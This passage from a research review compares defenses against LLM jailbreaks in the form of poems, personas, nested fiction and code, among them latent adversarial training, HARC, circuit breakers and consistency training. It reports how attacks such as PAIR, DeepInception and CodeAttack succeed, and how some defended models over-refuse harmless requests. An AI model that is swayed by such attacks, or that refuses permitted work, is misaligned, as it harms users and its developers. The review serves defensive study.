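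The argument holds only if the shift that a poem or script causes lies within the perturbation bound at the trained layers. In the earlier two-dimensional example, a plain harmful request had its activation at (5, 6), and one poem moved it to (2, 4). That shift is about 3.6 long, so a bound of 4 includes it and a bound of 3 doesn't. Another poem moved the activation to (9, 3), a shift of length 5. This is outside both bounds, but it leaves the projection onto the harm direction unchanged, so the model might refuse that poem anyway. When a shift is outside the bound, the argument no longer applies, but the defense may still work.

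Latent adversarial training may not protect the model even when rewriting a request as a poem shifts its activations by less than the training bound, because the adversary may miss the most damaging perturbation or the model may not fully learn to resist it. Measuring that shift is difficult because a poem is usually longer than the plain request, so their tokens don't match one to one. Researchers could still compare activations at the closing tokens of the prompt, which both versions share.

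No published study appears to have measured how far a literary rewrite moves a model's activations. Sorokoletova and colleagues compared attention patterns, which don't show the size of that shift. The condition is therefore untested for poems, scripts and stories.

*Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence about the direction of the shift for other jailbreaks. It compared harmful requests with successful jailbreak versions produced by four attacks: optimized strings of characters, AutoDAN, PAIR's rewrites and hand-written templates. On average, all four moved the activations at the end of the request roughly opposite to the refusal direction. Restoring the original value along that direction made the attacks largely ineffective. Attacks this different are unlikely to share a direction by chance, so a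 perturbation can plausibly imitate at least part of their effect. But the paper compared directions by cosine similarity, which ignores length, and rescaled the arrows in its plots to make them readable, so neither shows how large the shifts were.

Raising the bound on perturbation size improves robustness only up to a point. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that longer perturbations made Qwen2.5 7B more robust up to a length of 15. Beyond that, robustness declined slightly and the model refused more harmless requests. The team used a length of only 1.5 for Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, so a size that suits one model may not suit another.

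### Failures that the training did not anticipate

Casper and colleagues tested untargeted LAT on an image classifier, a text classifier and Llama 2 7B, but did not test it against jailbreaks. They planted backdoors in each model, then trained it further on data without the triggers. They compared LAT with random perturbations of the activations and with ordinary adversarial training, which perturbed image pixels or text embeddings.

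On images, LAT gave the best trade-offs between ordinary accuracy and robustness to 18 kinds of attack absent from training. Its advantage was much smaller on text, where it did only 1.1% better than embedding-space training across the range of trade-offs. The text classifier had to detect descriptions of people being injured, and the team tested it on passages people had written to fool it. This test is the closest to a literary rewrite because the passages are natural text.

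Training for robustness sometimes made models more vulnerable. Adversarial training on pixels left most saved versions of the image classifier less robust to the 18 other attacks than before. In Llama 2, some settings of all three methods, including latent adversarial training (LAT), strengthened a planted backdoor. A developer who trains against perturbations therefore can't assume that the model will resist untested literary forms at least as well as it did before, and has to measure the attack success rate on those forms before and after training.

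Targeted LAT did better on backdoors. Sheshadri and colleagues worked with five models that gave harmful answers when a prompt contained a secret keyword. Ordinary preference training did little to remove this behavior, but adding latent perturbations largely removed it in all five, even when the team knew nothing about the keyword. Xiao and colleagues compared the link between style and compliance to an accidental backdoor, so LAT might weaken that link too. However, verse is a much more diffuse trigger than a keyword, and nobody appears to have tried LAT for this purpose.

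### Targeted training on Llama 2 and Llama 3

Sheshadri and colleagues compared four ways of training Llama 2 7B to resist jailbreaks: refusal training alone, refusal training with embedding perturbations, refusal training with both embedding and latent perturbations, and R2D2. R2D2 is an older method that trains on optimized strings of characters, which it keeps updating as the model changes. The version with latent perturbations had the best average robustness. It needed nine times as many passes through the model as plain refusal training, while R2D2 needed 6,558 times as many.

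On Llama 3 8B, the team compared only refusal training and the full combination. The table's figures are all percentages. The first six rows show attack success rates, and MMLU is a test of general knowledge.

| Test | Original model | Refusal training | With embedding and latent perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 8.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| PAIR | 8.9 | 14.3 | 3.3 |
| Prewritten opening for the answer | 48.8 | 13.5 | 6.8 |
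| AutoPrompt (optimized strings) | 15.1 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| GCG (optimized strings) | 19.7 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| Many examples of compliance, plus GCG | 16.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 |
| MMLU accuracy | 63.8 | 63.9 | 61.3 |

Of these attacks, PAIR's fluent rewrites most resemble literature. Refusal training alone made the model somewhat more vulnerable to them, while adding perturbations brought PAIR's success rate below its rate on the original model. The table doesn't show how much of this effect came from latent perturbations and how much from embedding perturbations, because the third model had both. The measured rates also depend heavily on the judge. With a second judge, PAIR's success rate on the original model was 54.0% instead of 8.9%, although Sheshadri and colleagues report similar overall trends with both.

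In a separate comparison, an untargeted adversary gave similar or slightly worse protection against most attacks, and much worse against GCG and prewritten openings. In manual tests, the team also found that a question framed as curiosity about twentieth-century history could still get a harmful answer from the trained Llama 3. That framing is simpler than a story and resembles the past-tense questions that Andriushchenko and Flammarion studied.

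### Personas, rewrites and code

Later studies have tested LAT on more kinds of jailbreak, but a search found no test on verse, screenplays or other full literary rewrites. The closest tests use persona templates. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2026) tested four models against twelve attacks, including several personas and five kinds of persuasive rewriting. On three models, LAT had a higher safety score than the paper's own defense, which adjusts activations while the model runs. On the fourth, the two scored about the same. But the score combines all twelve attacks, so it doesn't show whether LAT worked as well on the rewrites as on the personas.

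The results for PAIR vary between studies. On Llama 3 8B, LAT reduced PAIR's success rate by 63% in the original study, but by only 31% in the tests by Yu and colleagues. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) found a reduction of 50%.

Yu and colleagues also tested ReFAT, their own variant, which removes the refusal direction during training instead of searching for a perturbation. This takes about a tenth as many passes through the model as LAT. On Mistral 7B, the hand-written templates had an ASR of 72.9% before training, 15.3% after plain refusal training, 10.1% with embedding perturbations and 6.5% with ReFAT. On Gemma 7B, the ASR was between 9% and 10% after all three kinds of training. Plain refusal training therefore provided most of the protection against these templates. ReFAT's remaining failures often involved an unusual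 style of answer, such as another language or very colloquial English, which suggests it may be weaker against harmful requests that ask for dialogue or dialect.

Hu and colleagues report the strongest evidence against relying on perturbations alone. They used a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text anywhere in a passage, to write natural prompts that would fit a given harmful answer. These prompts succeeded for 98% of harmful requests on the original Llama 3 8B, 94% after LAT and 88% after embedding-space training. LAT had cut the success rate of plain requests from 33% to 1%. An attack counted as successful if any of several answers was harmful, which raises all of these figures, but LAT's protection against plain requests clearly did not carry over to these prompts.

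Hu and colleagues limited the number of adjustments in their embedding-space training but not the length of the perturbations, so a tight bound can't fully explain its failure. The adversary may take the shortest route to compliance, and a natural rewrite may take another. When the team added 1,600 prompts from the diffusion model to the training data, the rate fell to 32%. Training with those prompts and no perturbations lowered it to 23%, but random changes to individual characters then succeeded 88% of the time. Prompt variety and embedding perturbations seem to protect against different attacks. However, the same method generated the training and test prompts, so the lower rates are not evidence that the protection transfers to a new form.

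Chen and colleagues tried to make the perturbations more varied. Their adversary has no target answer and instead looks for 64 directions at layer 10 that cause large changes at layer 20. It maximizes the nuclear norm of those changes, which grows when the changes are large and point in different directions. Two changes of length 1 have a nuclear norm of about 1.4 if they point the same way and 2 if they are perpendicular. Some of the perturbations made the model answer plain harmful requests in the style of a role-play or a computer program. Perturbations can therefore change an answer's form in some ways, but this doesn't show that they can imitate the effect of reading a poem.

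The table compares this method with targeted LAT on three attacks. The first three columns of figures are average harmfulness scores out of 100, and the last is the share of harmless OR-Bench prompts the model refused.

| Model and training | TAP rewrites | Other languages | Code | Harmless prompts refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, original | 34.3 | 15.8 | 23.3 | 5.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, targeted LAT | 17.7 | 6.4 | 19.9 | 21.5 |
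| Qwen2.5 7B, varied perturbations | 11.6 | 3.7 | 6.3 | 12.5 |
| Llama 3 8B, original | 21.2 | 10.0 | 22.3 | 10.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, targeted LAT | 7.8 | 4.2 | 19.2 | 38.4 |
| Llama 3 8B, varied perturbations | 6.3 | 3.5 | 8.3 | 19.5 |
| Mistral 7B, original | 65.5 | 34.5 | 25.9 | 1.2 |
| Mistral 7B, targeted LAT | 19.3 | 11.3 | 22.8 | 4.7 |
| Mistral 7B, varied perturbations | 11.2 | 6.2 | 8.9 | 4.2 |

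Targeted LAT cut the scores for requests in other languages by 58% to 67%, but cut the scores for requests disguised as code by only 12% to 15%. The varied perturbations did far better on code, even though training included no examples of that attack. This is the most encouraging sign that better perturbations could help against unfamiliar forms. But Chen and colleagues acknowledge that adding vectors only produces activations close to those the model already has, and that real jailbreaks probably change activations in more complicated ways.

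### Refusals of harmless requests

Targeted LAT nearly quadrupled the refusal rate on harmless prompts for all three models in the table. Models trained with the varied perturbations refused less often, but still about twice as often as the original Qwen and Llama models and more than three times as often as the original Mistral. The training data included 1,000 other OR-Bench prompts, so the models could refuse less familiar harmless requests more often.

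Results on XSTest conflict over whether LAT makes Llama 3 8B less willing to answer harmless questions. Yu and colleagues found that compliance with these questions rose slightly from 97.2% to 98.0% after LAT, while Hu and colleagues report a drop from 66.0% to 44.4%. The two teams must have measured compliance differently, because their figures for the original model are 31 points apart.

*Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models* (2025) adds a calibration step after training to reduce over-refusal. The defended model's average attack success rate over six jailbreak methods was 7.5%, compared with 32.6% for the original model. None of these studies measured refusals of harmless poems, scripts or stories.

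## Training harm recognition and refusal to occur together

*HARC*, a July 2026 paper by Shei Pern Chua and three colleagues, introduces Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling (HARC), which trains a model so that a harmful request activates both the harmfulness direction and the refusal direction. HARC works on only these two directions, while the adversary in latent adversarial training can push activations in any direction. The paper also compares several defenses on a jailbreak made of nested fiction.

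The method assumes that models often represent harm without acting on it. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* supports this with a comparison of 18 pretrained models and their chat versions. The pretrained models' activations already distinguished harmful from harmless requests. Later training did not systematically sharpen that distinction, but it strengthened the MLPs' push toward refusal in all 18 pairs. In six reasoning models, harm could still be detected in the activations while the model wrote out its reasoning, but the push toward refusal remained weak until just before the answer.

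### Three jailbreaks and their internal signals

The HARC team extracted harmfulness and refusal directions from the prompt, as Zhao and colleagues had. They also extracted both directions from the answer, using activations averaged over its first 32 tokens. For harmfulness, they compared harmful answers with ordinary helpful ones, and for refusal, they compared refusals with harmful answers. To get harmful answers from a model that normally refuses, they ablated its refusal direction.

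They then measured successful jailbreaks of three kinds along these directions in Llama 3.1 8B. CodeAttack turns a request into a code-completion task.

| Jailbreak | Harm signal in the prompt | Refusal signal in the prompt | Both signals in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do Anything Now (persona) | Strong | Suppressed | Strong |
| PAIR (rewriting) | Below that of harmless prompts | Present | Strong |
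| CodeAttack (code) | Close to that of harmless prompts | Close to that of harmless prompts | Weaker, but above that of harmless answers |

The last column matters most for literary forms. If a poem disguises a harmful request well enough that it seems harmless, the model might still represent the harm once it starts writing the answer, and a defense could use that signal to stop the answer. But the team measured each kind of answer at the token where its signal peaked, which favors strong readings. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that a model represented the same harmful answer as less harmful after a gradual, innocent-looking conversation, so the signal may not always appear.

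A model can recognize that a request is harmful and still write the harmful answer. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that removing the weights most responsible for harmful answers left models largely able to detect harm and explain it. Producing harmful answers and recognizing harm therefore seem to depend on partly separate parts of the model.

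The result for PAIR is the least certain. The team took its prompt directions from 300 AdvBench requests and 300 harmless ones, and *False Sense of Security* had shown that a probe trained on AdvBench mostly learned how those requests are phrased. PAIR's rewrites may have scored low on harm partly because they no longer sounded like AdvBench. Oddly, the rewrites also activated the refusal direction and still got harmful answers, whereas Yu and colleagues had found that PAIR moves activations away from refusal.

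On Qwen2.5 7B, persona and PAIR prompts kept moderate to high signals on both directions, so the clear division in the table is partly specific to Llama. CodeAttack prompts resembled harmless prompts on both models.

### The margin loss

For each request, HARC calculates two cosines. The first, p, compares the activation at the last token of the request with the harmfulness direction. The second, r, compares the activation at the template's closing tokens with the refusal direction. The losses are

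harmful request: max(0, m − p) + max(0, m − r)

harmless request: max(0, p) + max(0, r)

The margin m is 0.5. Suppose a harmful request has p = 0.45 and r = −0.10, which is roughly the pattern of a persona jailbreak. Its loss is 0.05 + 0.60 = 0.65, nearly all of it from the missing refusal signal. If training raises r to 0.40, the loss falls to 0.15. The loss reaches zero once both cosines are at least 0.5. A harmless request with p = 0.10 and r = −0.05 has a loss of 0.10, which training reduces by lowering p.

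HARC applies the same formulas to the average activation over the first 32 tokens of the answer, using the answer's own pair of directions. Two more terms complete the objective:

total loss = prompt loss + answer loss + 10 × KL + refusal loss

The KL term measures how far the model's word probabilities on harmless answers have moved from the original model's. The refusal loss is the ordinary fine-tuning loss on refusals. With a prompt loss of 0.65, an answer loss of 0.40, a KL term of 0.02 and a refusal loss of 1.20, the total is 2.45.

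The team trains with LoRA and applies the two direction losses at up to four layers. It chooses layers where harmfulness and refusal are most distinct, but where each concept's direction in the prompt still resembles its direction in the answer. These are layers 25 to 28 in Llama and 21 to 24 in Qwen. Because training moves the directions, the team extracts them again every 200 steps and blends 30% of the new directions with 70% of the old.

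Despite the method's name, no term in the loss makes refusal depend on recognition. Each part of the loss increases one signal on requests labeled harmful, regardless of the other signal. The team acknowledges that any coupling arises indirectly during training. Some coupling did arise, since the harmfulness and refusal directions became more similar in the trained layers, and persona and PAIR prompts moved close to plain harmful requests on both signals.

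The answer loss may have another weakness. The training data, as described, pairs harmful requests only with refusals, so the answer loss was apparently computed on refusals too. If so, the model never practiced recognizing a harmful answer in progress, which is the situation this part of the method is meant to handle.

### The same training data with different losses

HARC and the plain refusal fine-tuning baseline are trained on the same data, so differences in data can't explain HARC's advantage. The data consists of harmful requests from the circuit-breaker dataset, each paired with a refusal, and harmless conversations from UltraChat, a public dataset. But HARC also adds the KL term, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the two direction losses. An ablation adds HARC's components one at a time.

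The harm figures below are rescaled judge scores averaged over PAIR, persuasion (PAP) and CodeAttack, although *HARC* calls them attack success rates. *HARC* had GPT-4o rate each answer from 1 to 5, then subtracted 1 from the average and divided by 4. A score of 0.25 could mean that a quarter of the answers were fully harmful and the rest were refusals, or that every answer gave only general information.

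| Training | Llama 3.1 8B, harm score | Llama, XSTest refused (%) | Qwen2.5 7B, harm score | Qwen, XSTest refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.492 | 10.9 | 0.631 | 9.1 |
| Refusals only | 0.180 | 23.9 | 0.312 | 33.9 |
| Refusals and KL | 0.233 | 6.5 | 0.400 | 9.6 |
| Refusals, KL and prompt loss | 0.120 | 3.9 | 0.147 | 5.7 |
| Refusals, KL and answer loss | 0.113 | 7.8 | 0.217 | 10.4 |
| All parts (HARC) | 0.120 | 3.5 | 0.173 | 2.6 |

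Most of HARC's advantage in over-refusal comes from the KL term, which alone cut refusals of safe questions from 23.9% to 6.5% on Llama and from 33.9% to 9.6% on Qwen. Adding the direction losses then roughly halved the remaining harm score, which is good evidence that they reduce harm beyond what refusal data and a restraint on forgetting achieve.

Training at both positions did not make either model more robust than training at the better single position. It gave the lowest over-refusal, though a difference of a few points on 250 questions may be due to chance. The paper credits the combined loss with protecting against attacks that hide both signals in the prompt. CodeAttack is the clearest example of these, but on both models the full method scored slightly worse on it than either single-position version.

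### HARC, DPO, circuit breakers and RepBend

The main comparison covers more defenses, including direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains a model on pairs of answers to the same request, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one without a separate model to score them. The DPO training here used 3,000 pairs, each with one safe and one unsafe answer. The table gives harm scores for four jailbreaks, with 100 prompts each, and refusal rates on two sets of harmless requests.

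| Model and training | PAIR | PAP | Deep­Inception | Code­Attack | XSTest refused (%) | CoCoNot refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 0.470 | 0.655 | 0.245 | 0.350 | 10.9 | 7.4 |
| Llama, refusal fine-tuning | 0.047 | 0.037 | 0.090 | 0.455 | 23.9 | 27.5 |
| Llama, DPO | 0.035 | 0.040 | 0.035 | 0.157 | 48.8 | 22.1 |
| Llama, circuit breakers | 0.117 | 0.035 | 0.052 | 0.277 | 11.3 | 5.4 |
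| Llama, RepBend | 0.013 | 0.003 | 0.000 | 0.295 | 87.8 | 80.5 |
| Llama, HARC | 0.060 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.290 | 3.5 | 8.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, original | 0.748 | 0.728 | 0.637 | 0.417 | 9.1 | 9.4 |
| Qwen, refusal fine-tuning | 0.157 | 0.275 | 0.090 | 0.505 | 33.9 | 40.9 |
| Qwen, DPO | 0.345 | 0.397 | 0.157 | 0.397 | 16.5 | 15.4 |
| Qwen, circuit breakers | 0.515 | 0.483 | 0.647 | 0.392 | 5.7 | 8.1 |
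| Qwen, RepBend | 0.032 | 0.015 | 0.003 | 0.025 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Qwen, HARC | 0.140 | 0.040 | 0.010 | 0.340 | 2.6 | 4.2 |

HARC has the best overall balance on both models. On Llama, its lead over circuit breakers is small, with an average harm score of 0.092 against 0.120. On Qwen, the lead is large, but the team got only a partial effect from circuit breakers there, even after raising training steps from 150 to 500 and trying other layers.

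RepBend's low harm scores mean little, because its models refused nearly everything. This is probably not a fair picture of the method. Yousefpour, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety*, reported that it cut Llama 3 8B's average attack success rate over eight attacks from 34.0% to 3.1%, while compliance with XSTest questions slipped only from 85.1% to 84.1%. Their loss is

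½‖s‖ − α‖u‖ − β × similarity + γ × KL

Here s is how far training has moved the activations on safe text, and u is how far it has moved them on unsafe text. The similarity term draws the activations for different unsafe prompts together, which is meant to make refusals consistent. Unlike the rerouting loss in circuit breakers, the term in u keeps lowering the loss however far the unsafe activations move.

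Yousefpour and colleagues warn that results can be sensitive to the weights α, β and γ. The HARC team wrote its own version of the training code because the original was incompatible with its software. The team's description of the method squares the lengths of s and u, while the original formula does not. If the code did the same, the push away from the original activations would grow with distance, which might help explain the collapse. On Qwen, the retrained model's score for following instructions fell from 0.536 to 0.004, which suggests that retraining damaged the model generally as well as making it more cautious.

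### Nested fiction

*DeepInception* (2023) introduced the only attack in this comparison that uses fiction. The attack's nested scenes are meant to make harmful content a more probable continuation once the model has written the outer story.

On Qwen, circuit breakers barely changed the harm score for DeepInception, which was 0.647 compared with 0.637 for the original model. The scores for PAIR and persuasion fell by about a third, so weak training can't fully explain this. The result is more surprising because the team trained these circuit breakers on harmful prompts from WildJailbreak, some of which use scripts and detailed stories. Perhaps answers inside a nested story produce activations unlike those that the training rerouted. On Llama, however, the same defense cut the DeepInception score by 79%, so circuit breakers don't always fail against fiction.

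Plain refusal fine-tuning lowered Qwen's score on the DeepInception test prompts from 0.637 to 0.090, even though the training corpus contained none of those prompts and its harmful examples were short, direct requests. The protection therefore carried over from ordinary prose to a fictional frame the model had not been trained to refuse. Some of this may have been general caution, since the fine-tuned model also refused 33.9% of the safe questions in XSTest and 40.9% of those in CoCoNot.

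HARC reached 0.010 while refusing fewer of the harmless requests than the original model. This makes general caution a much less likely explanation here. However, neither harmless set contains nested stories, so a model that refused every nested story would have done just as well. The ablation does not include DeepInception, so we cannot tell whether the direction losses were needed or whether refusals and the KL term would have been enough.

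DeepInception is also an easy form of fiction to defend against. *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs* (2025) notes that it puts every request into one fixed template. The paper found it the weakest attack tested and easy to block with basic defenses, though it still succeeded 86% of the time on GPT-4.1 mini. In *Reasoned Safety Alignment*, three kinds of safety training raised Llama 3.1 8B's score against DeepInception from 0.51 to between 0.91 and 0.93, on a safety scale from 0 to 1. Against PAIR, the model scored only 0.69 to 0.83 after the same training.

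Results on a single template are weak evidence of how a defense would handle a thousand different folk tales. They do show that training on plain requests alone can teach a model to refuse harmful requests presented as fiction, at least when the fiction is this uniform.

HARC also protected larger models. It lowered the DeepInception score from 0.213 to 0.000 on Llama 3.1 70B and from 0.208 to 0.013 on Qwen2.5 72B. But refusals of CoCoNot's harmless requests also rose, from 2.0% to 7.4% on the Llama model and from 2.7% to 14.8% on the Qwen model.

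### Requests formatted as code

HARC helped much less against CodeAttack, lowering the score only from 0.350 to 0.290 on Llama and from 0.417 to 0.340 on Qwen. Refusal fine-tuning raised the score by about 0.1 on both models. *CodeAttack* (2024) had already found that safety training generalizes less well as the code becomes less like natural language.

The HARC team's explanation is that activations for code-formatted requests are nearly at right angles to both directions, so the loss gets almost no gradient from them. A gradient shows how a small change in the activation would change the loss, and training uses it to decide what to adjust. But the mathematics of the cosine points the other way. Draganov, Vadgama and colleagues (2025), in *On the Importance of Embedding Norms in Self-Supervised Learning*, give the size of the gradient for a cosine loss:

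size of gradient = sin(angle) / ‖h‖

For an activation h of a given length, the gradient is largest when h is at a right angle to the target direction. At length 5, the gradient is 0.20 at a right angle, 0.12 when the cosine is 0.8, and zero when the two are perfectly aligned. It varies only from about 0.17 to 0.20 between cosines of −0.5 and 0.5, so code, persona and rewritten prompts would all get gradients of nearly the same size if their activations were equally long.

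The loss would also be high. A code-formatted request with cosines of 0.02 and 0.01 has a loss of 0.97, which is higher than in the persona example above. The gradient could still weaken as it passes back through the model's weights, but the right angle would not be the cause.

A simpler reason is that the loss was never applied to such requests. The team checked that its training corpus contained no CodeAttack prompts, so these prompts contributed no gradient. This can't be the whole explanation either, because the corpus also lacked PAIR, PAP and DeepInception prompts, and HARC worked well against those.

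A more plausible explanation, which keeps part of the team's idea, is that training on plain requests strengthens the model's response to whatever features those requests have. Persuasive rewrites and nested stories may share more of these features than code does. The team similarly says that HARC amplifies an existing recognition of harm and doesn't create one. This explanation is compatible with the result on the larger Llama 3.1 70B, where the CodeAttack score fell from 0.688 to 0.242, perhaps because a larger model represents harm in code more clearly, although the study didn't measure that.

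Another defense shows that code-formatted examples aren't always necessary. In *Beyond Surface Alignment*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models on 2,000 harmful examples from the same circuit-breaker dataset. Their method, DeepRefusal, removes the refusal direction at randomly chosen layers and tokens while the model learns to refuse. Some training answers also begin with 20 to 25 tokens of harmful text, and the model must then switch to a refusal. The table shows attack success rates on CodeAttack.

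| Model | Original (%) | Refusal training (%) | Circuit breakers (%) | DeepRefusal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 87.1 | 58.8 | 45.7 | 0.2 |
| Llama 2 7B | 49.0 | 0.4 | 42.1 | 0.0 |
| Gemma 7B | 89.6 | 73.9 | 9.8 | 0.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 86.5 | 77.5 | 15.4 | 73.5 |

DeepRefusal almost eliminated the attack on three models without training on it, but barely helped on Mistral, where circuit breakers did far better. Latent adversarial training, tested only on Llama 3, left an attack success rate of 49.2%. Whether a defense works against an unfamiliar form of attack evidently depends on the method and the model as well as the training examples.

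On Llama 3, removing the refusal direction during training accounted for most of DeepRefusal's gain. With the harmful openings but no removal, the attack still succeeded 46.7% of the time. Removing the direction with a probability of 0.1 lowered this to 14.0%, and 0.3 lowered it to 0.8%. Over-refusal rose with the probability, from 20.0% with no removal to 28.5% at the chosen setting of 0.5 and 49.5% when the direction was always removed. Xie and colleagues measured over-refusal on 200 prompts from XSTest and OR-Bench and trained on 500 others from the same benchmarks, so the model could refuse less familiar harmless requests more often.

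A poem that uses imagery to replace the words that reveal its harmful intent may resemble code more than DeepInception's template. HARC's performance on such a poem depends on whether the poem activates the harmfulness direction.

### Adaptive attacks and later fine-tuning

The team took its test prompts from other researchers' published collections, so none of the attacks were adapted to HARC. This matters especially for PAIR, because a score of 0.060 on fixed prompts is weak evidence of how HARC would perform against an attacker who can keep revising them. The team also acknowledges that it did not test attackers who know how HARC works and try to avoid its two directions. Nasr and colleagues got past another defense, circuit breakers, with an adapted attack.

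None of the tests uses verse, a screenplay or a diary. The team has released both trained models, according to the *HARC* model card, so it would be fairly simple to test them on the requests that Bisconti and colleagues converted into poems.

HARC is also easy to remove. When the team fine-tuned the defended Llama model on harmful requests and answers, about 160 examples restored the original model's behavior, much as with plain refusal fine-tuning. Circuit breakers still gave partial protection until about 400 examples. The team attributes HARC's weakness to how little it changes in what the model represents, which protects the model's abilities but leaves little for an attacker to undo. Zhao and colleagues found that training a model to accept harmful requests hardly changed its internal judgment of harm, so such fine-tuning may remove only the refusal and leave recognition in place.

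Only someone who can retrain the model can attack it this way, but well-meant training can weaken HARC too. Applying DPO to the HARC version of Qwen, using pairs that favored safe answers, improved the CodeAttack score from 0.340 to 0.190 but worsened PAIR from 0.140 to 0.350 and DeepInception from 0.010 to 0.230. On Llama, the same combination reduced the PAIR, PAP and DeepInception scores to zero, but the model also refused 19.5% of CoCoNot's harmless requests. A developer who fine-tunes a HARC model on harmless stories or poems would need to retest its refusals.

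## Matching outputs or matching activations across prompts

Consistency training starts with a model that refuses a harmful request in plain prose and teaches it to react the same way when someone rewrites the request. It uses the model's own refusals, unlike style augmentation, which also trains on rewritten requests but takes its refusals from another source.

In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025), Irpan, Turner and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared two versions of the method. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) matches the model's outputs on the two prompts, and activation consistency training (ACT) matches its activations. James Chua and colleagues introduced BCT in 2024 to reduce sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users who are wrong.

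### The two losses

Each training example is a pair of prompts. The clean prompt might ask in one sentence how to make an illegal drug, and the wrapped prompt puts the same request inside instructions to play a boastful expert who never turns down a question. The model refuses the clean prompt but answers the wrapped one.

For BCT, the team saved the model's answer y to the clean prompt and then fine-tuned the model to give that answer to the wrapped prompt:

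BCT loss = −log P(y | wrapped prompt)

If the model gives its own refusal a probability of 0.02 after the wrapped prompt, the loss is 3.91. Raising the probability to 0.9 lowers the loss to 0.11.

ACT uses no answers at all. It compares the residual stream on the two prompts:

ACT loss = average of ‖h(wrapped) − h₀(clean)‖²

Here h₀ comes from a frozen copy of the original model and h from the model in training. The average covers every layer and every token in the ending that the two prompts share. If h₀ is (3, 4) and h is (5, 3) at one layer and token, the squared distance is 5. If training moves h to (3.5, 4), the squared distance falls to 0.25. Latent adversarial training searches for a damaging shift in the activations, whereas ACT trains the model to undo the shift that an actual prompt causes.

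The team limited ACT to the ending that the two prompts share because matching every token position made training unstable. This makes ACT weaker against jailbreaks that add text after the request, since the prompts then share less of their ending.

Activation matching had looked promising in an experiment that involved no training. The team ran Gemma 2 2B on multiple-choice questions that included a wrong suggestion, and replaced its activations with those from the same questions without the suggestion. The model then avoided the suggested answer 86% of the time, compared with 49% without the replacement. Replacing activations at a single layer raised the figure only to 65%, so the team trained on all layers.

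### Results on jailbreaks

Irpan and colleagues tested four Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with its reasoning turned off. They wrapped HarmBench requests by adding role-play, adversarial text before or after the request, or a long list of harmless requests around it. They kept only pairs in which the model refused the clean prompt and answered the wrapped one, which left 830 to 1,330 examples per model.

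The table gives attack success rates (ASRs) on two sets of jailbreaks and refusal rates on two sets of harmless prompts, all in percent. The WildJailbreak column covers only that dataset's harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

| Model and training | ClearHarm ASR | WildguardTest ASR | XSTest refused | WildJailbreak refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, original | 54.4 | 39.2 | 30.2 | 4.8 |
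| Gemma 2 2B, ACT | 16.9 | 21.9 | 30.2 | 6.7 |
| Gemma 2 2B, BCT | 2.1 | 16.8 | 32.6 | 7.8 |
| Gemma 2 27B, original | 71.3 | 44.4 | 25.6 | 6.7 |
| Gemma 2 27B, ACT | 13.5 | 24.6 | 24.4 | 4.8 |
| Gemma 2 27B, BCT | 3.5 | 17.4 | 27.9 | 9.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B, original | 88.8 | 51.4 | 10.5 | 1.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B, ACT | 72.4 | 43.2 | 10.5 | 0.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B, BCT | 33.7 | 20.3 | 14.0 | 7.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B, original | 76.4 | 55.5 | 7.0 | 2.9 |
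| Gemma 3 27B, ACT | 56.3 | 38.7 | 5.8 | 0.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B, BCT | 11.0 | 18.4 | 7.0 | 10.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, original | 67.8 | 47.2 | 10.5 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, ACT | 52.2 | 24.0 | 18.6 | 4.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, BCT | 2.9 | 8.4 | 22.1 | 26.9 |

BCT gave the lower ASR in every comparison. ACT did fairly well on the two Gemma 2 models but removed only about a fifth to a quarter of the successful ClearHarm attacks on the three newer models.

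On the Gemma models, ACT changed refusals of harmless prompts by less than three points in either direction. The eight-point rise on XSTest for Gemini fits less well with the team's conclusion that ACT had almost no effect on such refusals. That rise could be chance, because the test used only 86 XSTest questions. BCT raised Gemini's refusals of the harmless lookalikes from 1.9% to 26.9%. The team's training data included no harmless requests, and the team expects that adding some would fix this. *WildTeaming at Scale* supports that expectation, since harmless lookalikes in its training data largely prevented the same problem.

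The test set mixed kinds of jailbreak that were in the training data with kinds that were not, but the study doesn't report results for the unseen kinds separately, so its figures can't show how well either method transfers to them.

The source of the refusals seems to matter less than the idea of consistency implies. For the three newer models, the team also trained on refusals written by the previous generation of models. On Gemma 3 4B, these refusals lowered the ClearHarm ASR to 3.9%, compared with 33.7% for BCT. On Gemini, they left the ASR at 11.2%, which was worse than BCT, but the model refused fewer than half as many harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Much of BCT's protection probably comes from pairing jailbreaks with refusals, which ordinary refusal data also does.

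### Why activation matching fell short

Irpan and colleagues expected either that ACT would be too difficult to train or that its more direct control over the model's computation would make it much more effective. They write, "This expectation was wrong." They have not tested an explanation, but they speculate that ACT teaches the model to detect unsafe prompts with few false alarms and many misses, which would fit both the weaker protection and the low over-refusal.

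The two losses also change a model in different ways. When the team trained Gemma 3 4B against sycophancy, BCT pushed the activations on the two prompts further apart, and ACT hardly lowered BCT's loss. Using both losses on Gemini gave an average ASR of 6.6%, no better than the 5.7% from BCT alone. The team suspects that BCT's gradients overwhelmed ACT's, because ACT works best with a very small weight.

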